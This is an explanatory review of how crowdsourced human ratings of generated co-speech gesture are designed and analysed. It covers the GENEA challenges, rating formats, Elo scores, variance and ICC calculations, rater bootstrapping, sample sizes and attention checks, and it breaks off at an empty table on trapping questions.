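# Attention checks, recruitment and study timing in crowdsourced ratings of generated behaviour

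## How crowdsourced ratings of generated behaviour work

Generated behaviour is conduct, such as movements or facial expressions, that a computer program produces for an artificial character. A typical example is co-speech gesture, the hand and body movements that people make while they talk. A gesture-generation system takes recorded speech, sometimes with a transcript, and produces a sequence of body poses, which rendering software turns into a video of a talking figure. Game characters and social robots need such movement, and animating it by hand is slow.

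Developers judge systems that generate behaviour mainly by paying people online (raters) to watch short clips (stimuli) and give an opinion. A "system" is any source of motion in a study, including the motion-capture recordings of real people that most studies include as a point of reference. Motion capture tracks a performer's joints.

### Why automatic metrics have not replaced raters

Papers on gesture generation nearly always report some automatic metrics, which a computer can calculate in seconds. Speech does not determine gesture, so a speaker who says "over there" may point, nod or keep still, and any of these can look right. But a metric that measures the distance between the generated and recorded poses counts every alternative to the recorded gesture as an error.

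The most prominent metric, the Fréchet Gesture Distance, avoids this by comparing whole collections of motion. A neural network converts each clip into a list of features, and the metric measures how much the average and spread of these features differ between generated and recorded motion. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* that the result depends on which network is used, that researchers often train their own without checking it against human perception, and that scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

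Metrics have agreed poorly with raters' judgments. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) measured average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for seven gesture-generation systems. The system whose jerk was closest to a real person's received the lowest human-likeness ratings. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (Milkin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 metrics with the judgments of 101 raters on five qualities, including human-likeness and fit to the content of the speech. No single metric tracked all five, and the usual measure of whether gestures fall on the beats of the speech correlated negatively with all of them. Combinations of metrics did better, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 on clips held out from the fitting, but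 the data covered only 15 stretches of speech and four generation systems. The paper presents these combinations as proxies for raters but advises against using them as substitutes.

### One study from start to finish

The 2020 study by Kucherenko and colleagues followed the usual steps. It was the first GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenge, a joint test in which several research teams build systems from the same data. The study compared nine sets of motion: five from the teams' entries, two from older published systems, the recorded actor's real motion, and that same motion paired with the wrong speech.

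The organisers picked 40 speech clips before any team had submitted motion. Each clip lasted about ten seconds and formed coherent phrases. The organisers kept the choice secret and required motion for 20 minutes of speech, so no team could polish only the clips that raters would see. They then rendered all the motion on the same avatar, showing only the upper body, and froze the hands in a lightly cupped pose because the finger recordings were poor.

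The organisers ran two studies on these clips. Participants in one rated how human-like the motion looked in silent videos, while those in the other watched with sound and rated how appropriate the gestures were for the speech. The organisers recruited people from six English-speaking countries for both studies through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Participants in the human-likeness study received £5.75 and took a median of 33 minutes.

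After the instructions, each rater worked through ten pages. Each page showed seven or eight videos for the same speech segment, each from a different system and with its own slider from 0 to 100. Labels divided the slider into five bands from "Bad" to "Excellent". Raters could change a rating after seeing the other videos on the page. The organisers varied the order so that each speech segment appeared about equally often on the first page, the second and so on, and each system appeared about equally often at each slider.

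Three of the videos each rater saw were attention checks, which test whether the rater is attending to the task. Partway through each check, the rater received an instruction, in text or a synthetic voice, to give that video a particular score, and passed by setting the slider within three points of it. The organisers excluded everyone who failed a check, 23 people in the human-likeness study and 40 in the appropriateness study, and kept 125 in each. In the human-likeness study, each of the 125 supplied 67 usable ratings (ten pages of seven sliders, less the three checks), for a total of 8,375.

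A system's final score was the median of its ratings. For human-likeness, the real motion scored 72, the best generated motion 60 and the weakest 38. Individual ratings varied widely around these medians, partly because some raters are stricter than others. To reduce this effect, the organisers compared two systems using only pages that showed both, so that each comparison was between scores from the same rater. After they corrected for the number of tests, 24 of the 28 pairs of systems differed reliably.

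In the appropriateness study, real motion paired with the wrong speech scored 56, while the best motion-generation system scored 50. Raters were told to ignore the quality of the motion, but they seem to have rated convincing movement as more appropriate even when it was unrelated to the speech.

### Three response formats

Sliders on a shared page are one of three common ways to collect judgments. The simplest is the single rating, in which the rater watches one clip and scores it, usually from 1 to 5. The average score is the mean opinion score (MOS), which gesture researchers adopted from telecommunications. *GestureFAR* (2026), which introduced a new gesture system, used MOS with 20 raters and 240 videos, asking separately about realness, synchrony with speech and smoothness. A single rating places a system on an absolute scale, but the rater has to keep the meaning of "3" or "4" consistent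 from one clip to the next.

Putting several videos on one page lets raters compare them directly. The format in the 2020 challenge came from *HEMVIP* (2021), which adapted a listening test for audio quality to video. Its results agreed closely with those of earlier pairwise tests and took less effort to collect. Because a page can hold only a limited number of videos, the 2023 challenge still showed eight at a time, even though it had 15 systems. Any given pair of systems therefore seldom appeared on the same page, and the organisers had to give up the paired comparisons they had relied on before.

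The third format is the pairwise vote, in which the rater sees two stimuli together and states a preference. Some studies, such as *RoboGesture* (2026), force a choice. Its 100 raters each judged 40 pairs from a pool of 200, giving about 20 votes per pair. Others, such as *SiGnature* (2026), allow a tie, and some offer five options from a clear preference for one video to a clear preference for the other. The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of systems, from 10 pairs for five systems to 105 for 15.

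Researchers can report pairwise votes as simple win rates or fit a score to them. The Elo rating, familiar from chess, is such a score. If systems A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the usual form predicts that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two systems with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a system rated 200 points above another should beat it about 76% of the time. Because the formula uses only the difference between ratings, it can also predict the outcome for two systems that no rater has seen side by side, provided that comparisons with other systems link them.

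*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared single ratings with pairwise votes on generated gestures and found that both formats ranked the systems similarly and led to similar conclusions. Pairwise votes were slightly faster and produced somewhat more agreement between raters, while single ratings worked better for larger numbers of systems and gave information about absolute quality. Studies that use different formats are hard to compare, since a mean rating of 3.9 on a five-point scale cannot be converted into a win rate.

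### The GENEA Challenges and ITU-T P.808

The GENEA Challenges took place in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and each was much larger than the studies in most papers. The figures below, from Nagy and colleagues, include the older comparison systems but not the real motion.

| Year | Motion dataset | Generation systems | Clips | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trinity (one actor) | 7 | 40 | 250 |
| 2022 | Talking With Hands | 11 | 48 | 822 |
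| 2023 | Talking With Hands | 14 | 70 | 1,223 |

The first challenge used shared data, a shared avatar and a joint rating study, and later challenges followed this design. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* (2023), which describes the second challenge, explains that differences in the results then come only from differences between the methods.

Because of the odd result in 2020, the 2022 challenge also changed how raters judged appropriateness. Raters now saw two videos from the same system, one with motion that belonged to the speech and one with motion made for other speech, and picked the better match. Because the same system produced both videos, neither had an advantage in smoothness on average. A system that ignores the speech should score at chance.

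*The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Woo and colleagues, 2023) kept this method but increased the response options from three to five, coded from −2 to 2. Real motion averaged 0.81, the best generated motion averaged 0.39, and most entries scored just above zero. The challenge also added a study of whether a character's motion suited its conversation partner's behaviour. For human-likeness, it kept the sliders but hid the numbers to make clear to raters that the scale expressed an order rather than exact quantities.

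Research on speech quality has gone further towards fixed rules with ITU-T P.808, the international telecommunication standard for crowdsourced listening tests. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) first published it in 2018, and the edition in force is *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (ITU, 2021). It gives guidance on test material, experimental design and procedure for tests in which people listen at home on their own equipment. It describes these tests as a complement to laboratory listening, not a replacement. In the basic task, a listener gives each recording a single rating. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, released software that runs the procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Gesture research had no equivalent standard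 when the challenges began.

### Why results from different papers do not line up

Outside the challenges, most developers run their own rating study and choose which systems to compare theirs against. In *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) surveyed 26 papers from leading graphics and computer-vision conferences between 2023 and 2025. Human raters had directly compared only 19 of the 325 possible pairs of systems, just under 6%. Ten of those 19 comparisons were against weak baselines released with a dataset. For about three quarters of the pairs, the two papers had not even tested against the same third system. An earlier survey by the same group, covering 24 papers, also found 19 direct comparisons, out of 276 possible pairs.

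Published scores are hard to compare across studies because the same system can score differently in each. The DiffuseStyleGesture paper reported a motion quality score of about 4.1 out of 5 for its system and 4.2 for real motion. The later HoloGest paper tested DiffuseStyleGesture with 30 raters and reported 3.70 for the system and 4.61 for real motion. The gap between the system and real motion was therefore about 0.1 in the first study and 0.9 in the second, on nominally the same scale. The competing systems, the clips and the raters could all have contributed to this difference, and the published averages are not enough to separate their effects.

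Studies differ in many of these details. Some of the 26 papers in the 2024 survey by Nagy and colleagues used stick figures, while others used detailed characters. Raters judged naturalness in some studies and smoothness or realism in others. Unlike the later GENEA Challenges, none of the 26 had raters judge how well the motion fit the speech separately from the quality of the motion. Nagy and colleagues looked more closely at 12 papers and found that developers rarely reported who their raters were, never released the videos, and used attention checks inconsistently. They also cite evidence from research on synthetic speech that subtle design choices can change both the ratings and the ranking of systems.

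Clip lengths and rating scales still vary in 2026. *SiGnature* used clips of about seven seconds, while *DuoGesture* (2026) used 35-second clips and a five-point scale. Milkin and colleagues used ten-second clips and a seven-point scale.

In 2024, Nagy and colleagues proposed a permanent benchmark, the GENEA Leaderboard, as a remedy. Developers could submit systems at any time, and the organisers would run new rating studies several times a year and merge the pairwise votes into one Elo-style ranking. GENEA described the project as a cross between its own challenges and public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by their users' votes.

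How each study is run matters more in a rolling benchmark than in a single challenge. In a challenge, the same pool of raters judges all the systems over the same period, so lenient raters do not give any system an advantage. On a rolling leaderboard, a system that enters in autumn is judged by different raters from one that entered in spring. Pairwise votes reduce this problem, because a rater who is generous to one video in a pair is probably generous to the other too, but they do not remove it. For instance, if more of the autumn raters click at random, every win rate moves towards 50% and good systems look closer to bad ones than they are.

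The 2024 proposal promised detailed instructions on anything in a study that might influence the results, including attention checks, the recruitment of raters, the time of day and the duration of the study. It said the last two may affect the quality of responses, but gave no measurements for any of the four. It remained unclear how much each one affects the ratings, and whether it raises or lowers all systems' ratings together or changes how the systems rank.

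## How variation in ratings is measured

A system may score lower in a repeated study because the new raters were stricter with every system, because they disliked this one in particular, or by chance. Statisticians separate these explanations by treating each rating as a sum of parts and estimating how much each part varies.

### The parts of a rating

Seven parts cover most of what happens in a rating study. In the table, a "run" is one complete execution of a study.

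| Part of the rating | Meaning | When comparing two systems within one run |
|---|---|---|
| System quality | The system's average over all possible raters, clips and runs | The quantity of interest |
| Stimulus | Some clips get higher scores whichever system animates them | Cancels if both systems use the same clips |
| Rater leniency | One rater scores everything high or low | Cancels if each rater scores both systems equally often |
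| Rater taste | One rater likes a particular system more or less than other raters do | Remains; shrinks with more raters |
| Run offset | All systems score higher or lower in one run | Cancels |
| Run-by-system effect | One run favours a particular system | Remains; shrinks only with more runs |
| Residual noise | Everything else, such as a slip of the mouse | Remains; shrinks with more ratings |

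The run offset cancels only when the systems being compared were rated in the same run. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, therefore tell researchers not to compare mean opinion scores from separate listening tests. Anyone who wants to show that their system outperforms another should include both in the same test.

A system may also suit some clips better than others, and only using more clips reduces the uncertainty this causes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system's quality varies from clip to clip with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.4 points. The 15 clips that Milkin and colleagues used would then leave an uncertainty of about 0.10 points, however many people watched them. The BEAT2 protocol, a set of rules for rating gestures that Nagy and colleagues built around the BEAT2 motion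 dataset, uses 108 clips, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.04 points.

Few studies have measured the separate sources of variation in gesture ratings, but research on other generated material shows that differences between raters can affect scores more than differences between systems. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), a study of synthetic speech, Hindi listeners differed widely in their average scores, and many scored the same system very differently from one utterance to the next. After speaking to listeners, the researchers suspected that people were attending to different aspects of the speech.

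In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarised 290 sentences in emojis, and three people rated the summaries on a five-point scale. Because every rater scored every summary, the study could separate differences between raters from differences between models. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. These differences in leniency accounted for 22.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between the models accounted for 0.7%. The raters' tastes also differed. One gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no more for longer summaries. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two of three cases, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last depending on which rater was removed.

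### Why more votes do not always help

An invented example shows how the parts that remain affect precision. Suppose that rater taste has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and residual noise one of 0.8. If R raters each give a system n ratings, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

SE = √(0.6²/R + 0.8²/(R × n)).

The formula leaves out leniency and stimulus effects, on the assumption that they cancel in comparisons.

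| Raters | Ratings per rater for each system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.119 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.114 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.084 |

The second and third designs both use 600 ratings per system, but the one with more raters is much more precise. With 30 raters, the standard error cannot fall below 0.110, however many clips each person rates, because extra ratings from the same people reflect the same tastes.

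The same reasoning applies to whole runs. Suppose many raters in one run watch on phones. Fine finger movements are hard to see on a small screen, so a system that animates hands well loses its advantage. If the organisers recruit another thousand raters in the same way, many of them will watch on phones too. The extra ratings give a more precise estimate of how the system looks to that audience, but they do not bring the score closer to what other audiences would give.

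If this run-by-system effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the invented example, a single run of 300 raters gives a standard error of 0.107, while ten independent runs of 30 raters each give 0.049 with the same number of ratings. Only repeated runs can show how large the effect is, because every score in a single run combines the system's quality with the run's effect on that system.

### What correlation and the ICC can hide

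Researchers who repeat a study usually summarise the agreement between the two runs in one number. The most common is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If x and y are a system's scores in the two runs, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all systems, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the systems' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both runs put the systems in the same order.

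Pearson's and Spearman's correlation coefficients stay the same if every system's rating falls by half a point. Pearson's is also unchanged if all the gaps between systems shrink in proportion, as they can when some raters click at random. Spearman's depends only on the systems' rank order, so the size of the gaps does not affect it.

*Impact of the Number of Votes on the Reliability and Validity* (Naderi, Hoßfeld and colleagues, 2020) compared crowdsourced speech-quality scores with laboratory scores for the same recordings. The crowdsourced scores were offset from the laboratory ones, and the gaps between recordings' scores also differed. In one of the paper's three datasets, the two methods ranked the recordings in nearly the same order (Spearman correlation 0.971), but their scores typically differed by 0.485 points on the five-point scale. Shifting and stretching the crowdsourced scores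 to fit the laboratory ones reduced the difference to 0.169.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the usual model, in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the thing rated, an effect of the rater and an error. To compare runs instead of raters, one puts the run in the rater's place. If V stands for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of each part, the two main versions are

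ICC for absolute agreement = V(system) / (V(system) + V(run) + V(error))

ICC for consistency = V(system) / (V(system) + V(error)).

The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation counts an overall offset between runs as disagreement, while the consistency version ignores it. Both versions fall when particular systems are rated relatively higher in one run than in another, because the error term includes this run-by-system effect as well as noise. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for picking the highest-rated faces, but applying a fixed cut-off score requires absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a consistency value above the agreement value is a sign of systematic bias.

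All of these coefficients depend on how far apart the systems are. In another invented example, a study of five systems runs twice. In the second run, the first, third and fifth systems each lose 0.3 points, and the other two each lose 0.6. When the systems are widely spaced, they score 1.6, 2.3, 3.0, 3.7 and 4.4 in the first run. When they are close, they score 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2.

| Measure | Widely spaced systems | Close systems |
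|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Typical change in score (root mean square) | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The scores changed by the same amounts in both cases. When systems are widely spaced, a correlation near 1 is easy to reach, and even the stricter ICC is high. A benchmark that includes a few very poor systems can therefore show near-perfect repeatability while the order of its leading systems remains uncertain. Reporting the typical change in points alongside the coefficients avoids this problem.

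The ICC for individual raters is also very different from the ICC for their average. If a single rater has an ICC of ρ, the average of k raters has an ICC of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), a listening study, individual ratings of sarcasm had an ICC of only 0.15, while the group average reached 0.92. The average can be stable even when individuals agree little, if the group is large. The three raters of emoji summaries were too few, and their ICC rose only from 0.116 for one rater to 0.282 for the average of all three.

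### Resampling raters instead of votes

Most studies report a 95% confidence interval around each score, and many compute it by bootstrapping. A computer resamples the collected data with replacement, so some entries appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the scores. It repeats both steps thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results for each score.

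If the computer draws single votes, it treats ten votes from one person like votes from ten people. In the invented example with 30 raters and 300 ratings per system, this gives a standard error of about 0.058, half the true value of 0.119. The 300 ratings carry only as much information as 71 ratings from 71 different people. Drawing whole raters, each with all of their votes, accounts for the similarity among one person's votes and gives an interval of the right width.

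Resampling individual scores can make the confidence interval for the difference between two systems too wide. If each rater scores every system once, a rater's leniency cancels out in that difference. Resampling without keeping each rater's scores together loses this cancellation, so differences in leniency between raters widen the interval.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how having the same people rate many items affects significance tests on text data. They simulated two models, one of which matched human judgments better, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. One dataset contained safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people, who each rated every conversation. When the simulation drew new raters for each conversation, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value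 of 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) When it kept the same raters across conversations, the p-value rose to 0.045. In a second dataset, online comments were rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same people rating every comment in a batch. Accounting for these batches meant that a significant result required two to five times as many ratings.

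The error was far larger in the emoji study. A conventional test, which treated the three raters as the whole population, found reliable differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of language models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a wider population, none of the differences was reliable. They estimated that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that no number of sentences would be enough with only three. The estimate of 27 is probably too low, because the models' averages differed by less than would be expected from rater taste alone. The data therefore give little evidence of a true difference that more raters could detect.

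The choice matters less when the differences are large. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared pairs of research proposals written by language models and fitted the model that underlies Elo ratings. The study grouped its comparisons by research context rather than by rater, but the same principle applies. Drawing whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions.

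For gestures, the published account of the BEAT2 benchmark is unclear about how the intervals were calculated. Nagy and colleagues write that they resampled individual votes for motion realism, but they describe the same method as a rater-level bootstrap when they apply it to speech fit. The difference matters because each rater cast about 25 votes and saw each system six or seven times on average, so one person's taste could affect several votes. The leading systems are also close together. In the extended results, the interval for real motion runs from 1100 to 1136 Elo points, and that for ConvoFusion, one of the best generation systems, runs from 1071 to 1097. If the analysis resampled individual votes, the correct intervals could well overlap. The team has released its votes, so others can check this.

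Resampling only the raters does not account for the choice of clips. A claim about speech in general also requires resampling the clips, as Pandita and colleagues did with their conversations. No form of resampling can estimate the variation between runs from a single run's data.

### How many votes and raters a study needs

The best-known figure for the number of votes needed comes from research on speech quality. Naderi and colleagues drew samples of 10 to 200 votes per condition (one type of damage to the speech signal) from each of their three crowdsourced tests, repeating each draw 250 times. Agreement with laboratory scores improved quickly at first and levelled off between 60 and 100 votes, as did agreement between raters. The researchers recommended at least 60 votes per condition.

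With that many votes, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.4 points wide on the five-point scale. Narrowing it to 0.3 took 115 votes. With intervals 0.4 wide, a study can reliably separate two systems only if they differ by at least roughly 0.3 points. That is precise enough to tell a clear telephone line from a bad one, but not to rank gesture systems that are nearly equal.

The standard error also depends on how many people supply the votes. In the largest of the three tests, 68 people supplied an average of 217 votes per condition, about three each. The simulation drew raters separately for each condition, and the intervals treated the votes as independent. With the invented standard deviations used above, the standard error of 60 votes is 0.129 if they come from 60 people and 0.266 if they come from six, though both designs would satisfy a rule based only on the number of votes.

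More recent research has examined how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more ratings per item. Most of it concerns labels for text, and the findings seem to conflict. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found in simulations that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each could give more repeatable results. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a similar conclusion for measures that compare the spread of human answers. For these, a total of 1,000 responses or fewer was often enough, usually with more than ten per item. But for accuracy, which uses only the most common answer to each item, one or a few responses per item generally worked best.

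Two other studies favour collecting few ratings per item and covering more items. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which paid people to check explanations of what the units in a neural network respond to, found that one or two raters per input gave the lowest error for most budgets. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how groups of people would label emotions in conversations. In all 15 budget settings, spreading labels over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and significantly better in 14.

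The results differ mainly because the studies estimate different things. Estimating how opinions about one item are distributed requires many ratings of that item. A gesture benchmark is usually meant to estimate only each system's average rating, and for that a second rating of the same clip is less useful than a new person's rating of a new clip. Testing an automatic metric against human scores for individual clips, however, requires many ratings per clip.

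New raters cost more than extra ratings, however, because each one must read the instructions and practise. Let c be the cost of bringing in a rater, measured in units of what it costs to have that person rate every system once more. The most precise design for a given budget then has each rater score each system

n = √(c × V(noise) / V(taste))

times. If c is 9, the invented figures give n = 4, well below the ten ratings in the original design. The formula assumes that people rate as carefully at the end of a session as at the beginning, and fatigue would make the best number smaller still.

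## Attention checks: what they catch and what they change

Calculations of how many raters a study needs assume that every rating comes from someone who watched the clip. Online raters work unobserved, and some click through while doing something else. Their careless votes make systems look more alike than they are. Attention checks limit this effect by identifying careless raters. The checks also change who is left in the sample, and perhaps how people rate.

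Gesture researchers have published their rules for attention checks and some counts of failures. But the GENEA and BEAT2 studies gave checks to every rater, so they cannot show what effect the checks had. Evidence of their effect comes from tests of speech and video quality and from online surveys.

### Kinds of check

Gesture studies mostly use instructed-response checks, which tell the rater which answer to give. In the BEAT2 protocol, the software picks one of the five response options at random and displays an instruction to choose it in high-contrast text over one of the two videos. When the study has sound, Nagy and colleagues give the instructions for half of the checks in a synthetic voice that replaces part of the speech in one video. Speech researchers call such items trapping questions. The listening test in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) used them with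 spoken prompts.

The same listening test included gold questions, which look like any other item but have an answer the organisers already know. These were recordings of extremely good or bad quality, which every attentive listener should recognise. When listeners compare two recordings, an identical pair can serve the same purpose. For this check, the P.808 software plays the clean reference twice, and an attentive listener should hear no difference.

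Repeated items test consistency. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025), a study of personality questionnaires, repeated some earlier questions and added bogus ones that call for a negative answer. It kept 307 of 339 respondents. Repeated items work less well for gesture votes, because a careful rater who finds two clips nearly equal may choose a different one each time.

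Some checks are questions about what the rater saw or heard. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of subtitled talks, asked after each video about a beep or background noise to make sure participants had the sound on. It excluded 19 of 250 people for failing.

Researchers can also test whether a rater gives a known reference the top score. This idea comes from MUSHRA, a listening test in which one version on each page is the undamaged original. A rater who repeatedly marks the original down is either not listening or cannot hear the damage. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) describes software that uses deviation thresholds to discard unreliable scores as they arrive.

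Recorded human motion, the obvious reference for gestures, does not always deserve the top rating. *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge* reports that raters in 2022 found some synthetic motion significantly more human-like than the recordings. In the extended BEAT2 results, a newer model called Seamless reached 1112 Elo points against 1118 for real motion. Under the Elo formula, real motion would be expected to win only 51% of votes between the two. Excluding anyone who preferred Seamless would therefore reject almost half of the careful raters and inflate the score of real motion.

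### Placement and pass rules in gesture studies

The BEAT2 protocol has 25 rating screens and spaces four checks evenly between 20% and 80% of the way through the study, about one every five screens. The 2022 GENEA Challenge also used four checks. In its human-likeness studies, it placed them on random pages, with no more than one per page and never on the video of real motion. Random placement prevents raters who have taken similar studies from predicting where the next check will come. Even spacing ensures that every rater faces checks both early and late, although no check falls in the last fifth of a BEAT2 session, when raters are most likely to be tired.

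In both designs, the message appears a few seconds into the clip, so raters who watch only the opening of each video will usually miss it. BEAT2 clips last seven to twelve seconds, so raters have to watch a good part of each one to be sure of passing.

The required response to attention checks varied. The 2022 human-likeness studies kept the slider task from 2020. In the speech-appropriateness studies, raters had to press a button that reported the video as broken. Raters could have used that button to skip through the study, so the organisers kept it inactive for the first five seconds of each page. They removed anyone who pressed it more than three times on pages without a check. BEAT2 raters choose one of the ordinary response options. They can skip up to three screens if videos fail to load, and a fourth skip ends the session and leads to a manual review.

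| Study | Checks | Failures that cost the rater payment | Failures that remove the rater from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENEA 2022 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| GENEA 2023 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| BEAT2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The payment rule is the same throughout because Prolific does not let researchers reject a participant over a single failed check. The GENEA organisers applied the same threshold to the analysis in 2022 and 2023, but in 2020 they excluded anyone who failed one of three checks. In BEAT2, participants who fail one check are paid, but their votes are not counted. The P.808 software similarly rejects a submission if the participant answers a trapping question incorrectly, but only leaves the ratings out of the analysis if the mistake is on a gold question.

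### How often careless raters pass

With five response options, a rater who clicks at random passes each check with probability 0.2. The chance of passing all four checks is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The chance of failing exactly one is 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8, or 2.56%, so about 2.7% of random clickers fail at most one.

A rater who attends to 70% of screens and guesses on the rest passes each check with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of rater, assuming the checks are independent.

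| Rater | Passes all four checks | Fails at most one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| Has the sound off (two text and two spoken checks) | 4% | 36% |
| Watches only one of the two videos | 13% | 48% |
| Attends to 70% of screens | 33% | 76% |
| Is attentive but misses 2% of checks | 92% | 99.8% |

Both rules remove nearly all random clickers. They differ most for raters who pay attention some of the time and for those who cannot hear the speech they are supposed to judge. A rater with the sound off can read the two text messages but has to guess the spoken ones, and has a better than one-in-three chance of failing no more than one check. The stricter rule, which allows no failures, reduces the chance of passing to one in 25, but it also excludes the 8% of attentive raters who fail at least one check.

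Suppose that 5% of recruits click at random, 15% attend to 70% of screens, and the other 80% are careful but miss 2% of checks. With no exclusions, nearly a tenth of all votes would be guesses, and a true gap of 200 Elo points between two systems would appear as 177. Excluding raters after two failures would bring the apparent gap to 191, and excluding them after one would bring it to 195. Either rule provides most of the benefit because both remove the random clickers. The order of the systems would be the same in all three cases, apart from chance.

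The published counts suggest that attentive raters miss fewer than 2% of checks. In the two human-likeness studies of the 2022 challenge, one of the 271 raters in the analysis had failed a check, as had 24 of the 551 in the two appropriateness studies. The BEAT2 rule would have removed these 25 as well, or 3% of the 822 raters. Even if all 25 failures were lapses by attentive people, the 822 raters missed only about 0.8% of their checks.

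The same counts limit how many raters who paid attention only some of the time can have remained in the analysis. In a group of people who attend to 70% of screens, more would fail exactly one check than pass them all. Among the 2022 raters, more than 30 times as many passed every check as failed exactly one.

These counts cover only the raters the organisers kept, however, so they leave out everyone who failed twice or more. In 2020, 16% of people failed at least one check in one study and 24% in the other. If failures were anywhere near as common in 2022, almost everyone who failed must have done so more than once. That would suggest that a minority hardly watched, a majority watched throughout, and few people were in between. The choice between the two rules would then make little difference.

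### Passed and failed submissions in speech tests

The clearest comparison of people who pass and fail comes from speech-quality research. Naderi and Cutler ran the same P.808 listening test five times, with different listeners each time. The test compared untreated noisy speech with the output of four noise-removal programs. For each filter, they split the submissions into those that passed and those that failed, and calculated each group's mean opinion scores in each run. They then measured how well each group's scores agreed across the five runs.

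The intraclass correlation was 0.705 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.063 for those that failed, so almost none of the variation in the failed submissions' scores reflected real differences between the noise-removal programs. With all filters combined, including those for the listener's equipment and surroundings, the figures were 0.719 and 0.286.

The comparison overstates how much worse the failing listeners were, because averages of fewer ratings have a lower ICC however careful the raters are. The groups differed in size, and the failed groups were probably much smaller, since the software approved about 89% of submissions overall.

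A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Naderi and Cutler also calculated the ICC after subtracting the noisy speech's score from the others in each run, which removes the run offset. This ICC was 0.899 for submissions that passed the gold question and 0.281 for those that failed. Suppose that the listeners who failed were as careful as the others, and that all the remaining disagreement was due to chance. If their group was an eighth the size of the other, its ICC would be about 0.53. If only 5% of submissions failed, it would be about 0.32, close to the reported 0.281.

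Naderi and Cutler did not report how many submissions failed the gold question. They warn that the unequal groups make it impossible to determine each filter's exact effect. They also found no significant difference for any filter in how consistently the two groups ranked the conditions. An organiser mainly needs to know how much the final scores change when the failures are removed. That depends on how many there are, because a few poor raters have little effect on an average of mostly good ones.

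Trapping questions removed even fewer people. Only eight submissions across all five runs failed them, partly because the software showed listeners an example during training. Naderi and Cutler nevertheless defended using them, citing earlier research in which trapping questions encouraged people to work more carefully.

### How checks may change behaviour

One of those earlier experiments compared three kinds of trapping question with no trapping questions. Babak Naderi and his colleagues ran it on a German crowdsourcing app, and Deutsche Telekom presented the results to the ITU in *Speech quality assessment in crowdsourcing* (2017). The 179 participants rated 200 recordings of damaged German speech that already had laboratory ratings. The app assigned each person to one of four groups and presented the recordings in batches of five.

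The control group had no trapping questions, while the other three groups had one extra recording in each batch. In the first group, a voice interrupted the extra recording, said that the platform wanted people to work conscientiously, and asked for a particular answer. In the second, animal noises interrupted it, and participants had to name the animals immediately. The third group heard the same noises but had to name the animals at the end of the batch, so anyone who had not been listening would have to play everything again.

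| Trapping question | Failed responses | Correlation with laboratory scores | Typical difference from laboratory scores (points out of 5) | Conditions that matched the laboratory (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
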